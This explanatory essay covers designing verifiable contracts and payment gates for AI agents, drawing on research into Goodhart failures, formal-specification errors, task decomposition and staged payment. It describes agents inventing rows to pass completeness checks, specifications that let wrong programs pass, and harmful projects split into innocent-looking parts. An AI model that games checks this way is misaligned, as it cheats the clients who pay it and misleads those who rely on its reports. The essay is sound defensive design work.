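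In the invoice job, a program can check whether a row is complete but not whether the agent looked again at a blurred scan. If the gate releases payment for complete rows, an agent trying to maximise profit will fill in the values it can't read by guessing.

The argument for a fixed wage assumes that the worker would do some useful work without a bonus, and would divide it as the employer asks. That may be true of an employee or a long-standing supplier, but it is a poor assumption for an unknown operator, who could take a fixed payment and disappear. The argument also assumes that the two kinds of work compete for the same effort, which isn't always true. For example, reading a scan properly makes the row both complete and accurate.

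An imperfect check can therefore still be better than none. Suppose that of 100 unknown providers, 40 deliver usable tables and 60 deliver worthless ones. Paying everyone 200 USDC costs the client 500 USDC per usable table. If a check rejects half of the worthless tables, the client pays for 70, and the cost drops to 350 USDC:

> 70 × 200 / 40 = 350

If the dishonest providers learn to pass the check, the cost returns to 500 USDC. The check does harm only if it makes good providers worse. If ten of the 40 good providers stop rereading difficult scans because nobody pays them for it, and their tables become unusable as a result, the cost rises to 667 USDC. So before adding a check, the client should ask what its good providers might stop doing.

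### Four ways a measure can fail

*Goodhart's law* says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, illustrated here with the invoice job:

- *Regressional*: the client hires the agent with the best score in a trial, but part of that score was luck.
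- *Extremal*: a fast agent is usually a competent one, but an agent that returns 10,000 rows in two seconds hasn't read the scans.
- *Causal*: accurate tables have the right total, but correcting the total doesn't make the rows accurate.
- *Adversarial*: the provider knows what the client measures and builds a worthless table to suit it.

The first is the mildest. If ability and luck are independent and both follow a normal distribution, then:

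> expected ability above average = score above average × (variation due to ability / total variation)

If half of the variation in scores comes from luck, an agent that scores 4 points above average is probably only about 2 points better than average. Choosing it is still better than choosing at random. The other three can make a higher score worthless or even a bad sign.

All four failures require the measure and the goal to differ in some situation the agent can reach. A proof that the import script preserves every invoice's total rules out changed totals, but the script could still lose the dates. The paper classifies the failures but doesn't estimate how often each occurs, so it is more useful for finding weak claims than for deciding whether a check is worth having.

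### Gaps that a court would fill

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares an AI system's stated objective to a contract. Contracts always have gaps, because people can't foresee every situation and writing down the ones they do foresee takes time. In one example, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way and the reward doesn't account for it, the robot may knock it over. A human worker would walk around the vase even if it wasn't in their contract, because customs, and if necessary a court, fill in the missing term.

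A transcription company that delivers 10,000 invented rows would have little chance of persuading a judge that the contract asked only for complete rows. A gate would pay the company, because it applies the claim as written.

This argument is strongest if the gate is the parties' only agreement. They can also sign an ordinary contract that lets the client recover the money, though a lawsuit over 200 USDC is rarely worthwhile. Today's language models know far more about unwritten expectations than a simple robot does, so an agent probably understands that the client wants real suppliers. But its operator gets the same 200 USDC if the agent invents them.

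### How often AI writes the wrong formal statement

In the cases so far, the parties chose the wrong claim. They can also choose the right claim in ordinary language but lose part of it when translating it into a formal statement. Few clients can write formal statements, so an AI model will often do it for them. The proof checker can't catch a mistranslation because it performs what Koomullil calls *computational verification*, which tests an output against a stated specification, rather than *semantic verification*, which would test it against reality.

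The most careful measurement comes from Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*. They gave AI systems 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks to translate into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that Lean accepted as well formed. Two AI judges accepted 131 of these as faithful and rejected 67. Human reviewers then examined all the rejections, and a majority agreed that 54 were wrong. At least 27% of the well-formed translations therefore said something different from the original:

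> 54 / 198 ≈ 27%

Some translation errors would hurt the client, and others would hurt the provider. One translation contained a condition that was always true, so it would not have protected the client as a clause. Another concerned sets of matrices that contain the inverse of each of their members. Lean's mathematical library assigns zero as a placeholder inverse to matrices that have no inverse, so the set containing only the zero matrix met every condition but contradicted the conclusion. The translated statement was therefore false, and a provider whose payment depended on proving it would never get paid.

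Letting the agent correct its work using Lean's error messages raised the share of well-formed translations by an average of 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points were translations that the judges rejected. An agent that keeps editing until the errors stop can end up with a valid statement that means something different from the original. Taking many steps was a warning sign, because when the agent had access to the error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24.

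Newer models seem to do much better. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2, the only judge, rejected 54 of the two models' well-formed translations, but a review by AI models classified only four of these as translation errors. The true error rate is unknown, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. Opus 5.5 also helped review its own work, and both tested models may have seen the textbooks in training.

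Statements about software are closer to what a gate would check. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) tests a system that generates several translations of each assertion and picks one. The reported success rates on the main test set are 89.7% and 75.7% with two open models, so even the better rate leaves about one assertion in ten wrong.

The risk is greater if the model sees the program while writing the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 1,403 small C programs, each with its requirement, and asked for formal specifications. Of these programs, 903 gave wrong answers, so a good specification should have made their verification fail. Some specifications let wrong programs pass because they were too weak to expose the bug or described what the program did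 instead of what it should have done. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve this. If the client wants a proof about the import script, someone other than the agent that writes the script should therefore write the specification, before anyone sees the script.

People make these mistakes too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) corrects a widely used set of formal mathematics problems. Some of the problems were oversimplified, and others were impossible to prove because of errors in their formal statements. Expert reviewers for *ReForm* (2025) also found errors in collections that other experts had curated.

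None of these figures is an error rate for contracts. A budget clause is much simpler than a theorem in topology. But a textbook theorem usually has a settled meaning, and a client may not have decided what it wants.

### Translating the claim back

A client who can't read Lean can ask for the formal statement to be translated back into ordinary language. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this with two AI models. The first reads only the formal statement and describes it in plain English. The second compares this description with the original request. The first model isn't given the request because it might then describe what the statement was supposed to mean instead of what it does mean.

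One example is a request for a program that sorts a list. The formal statement requires the output to be in increasing order but doesn't require it to contain the original items, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The missing requirement is easier to notice in the plain-English description.

Of 362 specifications in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, 182 were faulty, and all 182 passed Dafny's own verifier. The tool caught 94.5% of them and wrongly disputed about 8% of the good ones. The faults were planted deliberately, so the test doesn't show how often AI models make such mistakes or how well the tool finds the ones they do make. With the strongest judge in the study, the extra step made almost no difference compared with asking a single, well-informed question.

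The client should also test the draft claim against examples. If the claim is "10,000 complete rows", somebody can show the client a table of invented suppliers that satisfies it and ask whether the client would be happy to pay for that table.

### Reviewed templates and recorded assumptions

Templates let many contracts reuse this work. A template for transcription jobs could include the random sample, the check of the largest invoices and a test for duplicates, so each client only fills in the numbers. Experts can justify spending days on a template that thousands of people will use, but a mistake they miss affects all of those contracts. Dishonest providers also have more reason to study a popular template than a single client's claim.

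Some assumptions will remain whatever the template says. Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to list them before signing, along with the evidence for each, who answers for it and what happens if it fails. The parties may also simply accept a risk, as long as they record it. For the travel budget, the list might say that the payment provider answers for its card limits, and that a deposit covers any overcharge. The list prevents later arguments about who was responsible for the known assumptions, but it can't reveal one that nobody thought of.

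### Splitting work into parts that can be checked

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), proposes a rule called *contract-first decomposition*. Before delegating a task, the client or its agent asks whether anyone can verify the result precisely. If the task is too subjective, complex or expensive to verify, they keep dividing it until each part suits an available check.

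One part of the spending report could list the five suppliers whose prices rose most, and another could calculate what the client would save by switching. A program can check both against the invoice table, leaving a human reviewer all of the available time for the recommendation, which remains a matter of judgment however the report is split.

An agent's work can also pass every individual check and still fail as a whole. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. The agent can satisfy both requirements by booking a flight to Lisbon in May and a hotel in Oslo in June.

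The invoice job has the same problem if ten agents transcribe 1,000 invoices each. One agent may write 3 April as 03/04 and another as 04/03. Someone may have scanned an invoice twice, and if the copies land in different batches, neither batch contains a duplicate. The contract needs at least one claim about the combined table, such as that all dates use the same format and no invoice number repeats for the same supplier.

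Small error rates add up as well. If each of ten parts is right 95% of the time after passing its check, and the errors are independent, all ten are right only 60% of the time:

> 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Tomašev and colleagues point out that a criminal could deliberately exploit this gap by dividing a harmful project into tasks that each look innocent. A provider that checks only its own task may never find out what it helped build.

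### Paying in stages and holding part back

When no claim that is practical to prove covers the whole outcome, the client can make less money depend on each claim. Suppose the client pays 20 USDC for each of ten batches, and honest work costs the provider 12 USDC per batch. Suppose also that the client always discovers an invented batch soon after paying for it and then ends the job.

Inventing a batch earns the provider 20 USDC instead of a profit of 8, but it gives up all later batches. It therefore does best to deliver nine good batches and invent the last one, when it has nothing left to lose. If the client discovers a bad batch only some of the time, it has to do so at least 60% of the time to keep the first nine honest. This is because on the ninth batch the provider would save 12 USDC by cheating and risk the 20 USDC it could still collect for the tenth:

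> 12 ≤ p × 20, so p ≥ 0.6

Staged payment limits the client's loss but doesn't protect the client at the end of the job, so the client can hold back part of the price until it has used the table for a while. Under many construction contracts, the builder receives the last few percent only after repairing any defects. For the invoices, the real test might be whether the amounts agree with the suppliers' next statements.

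Let H be the amount held back and q the chance that a bad batch shows up in time. Cheating on the last batch doesn't pay if the expected loss is at least the saving:

> q × H ≥ 12

With q = 90%, H must be at least 13.33 USDC, or about 7% of the price. Without stages, the provider could invent the entire table and save 120 USDC, so the client would have to hold back at least 133 USDC. Combining stages with a holdback therefore withholds much less of an honest provider's payment than using a holdback alone.

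The provider still has to wait for its money, and a dishonest client could invent complaints to keep the roughly 14 USDC. The trigger should be something the client doesn't control, such as a supplier's signed statement. If nobody reports a problem by a set deadline, the provider should receive the money.

Some errors will appear only after the dispute period has ended. Tomašev and colleagues propose letting these errors still lower the provider's reputation, which gives a provider who wants more work a reason to fix old mistakes.

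### Asking a person before an irreversible step

Holding money back doesn't help when money can't repair the damage, such as when the agent has deleted the original scans. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to get explicit confirmation from a person before any irreversible or high-consequence action. A person may notice that a request makes no sense even though it satisfies every clause, such as a request to book a hotel in Oslo for a trip to Lisbon.

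This works only if the person looks at what they're approving. Approving all 10,000 supplier payments at ten seconds each would take the client almost 28 hours, and most people would start clicking "yes" without looking long before the end. Tomašev and colleagues call this *alarm fatigue*, and want routine steps to go through without interruption while risky or unusual ones require more thought.

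For the invoices, the gate could pay known suppliers automatically up to a daily limit and require a person's approval for large payments and new bank details. It should show the person the actual account number and amount next to the scan, because a summary written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake. The client needs to choose these rules carefully, since no person will see a payment that the gate wrongly classifies as routine.
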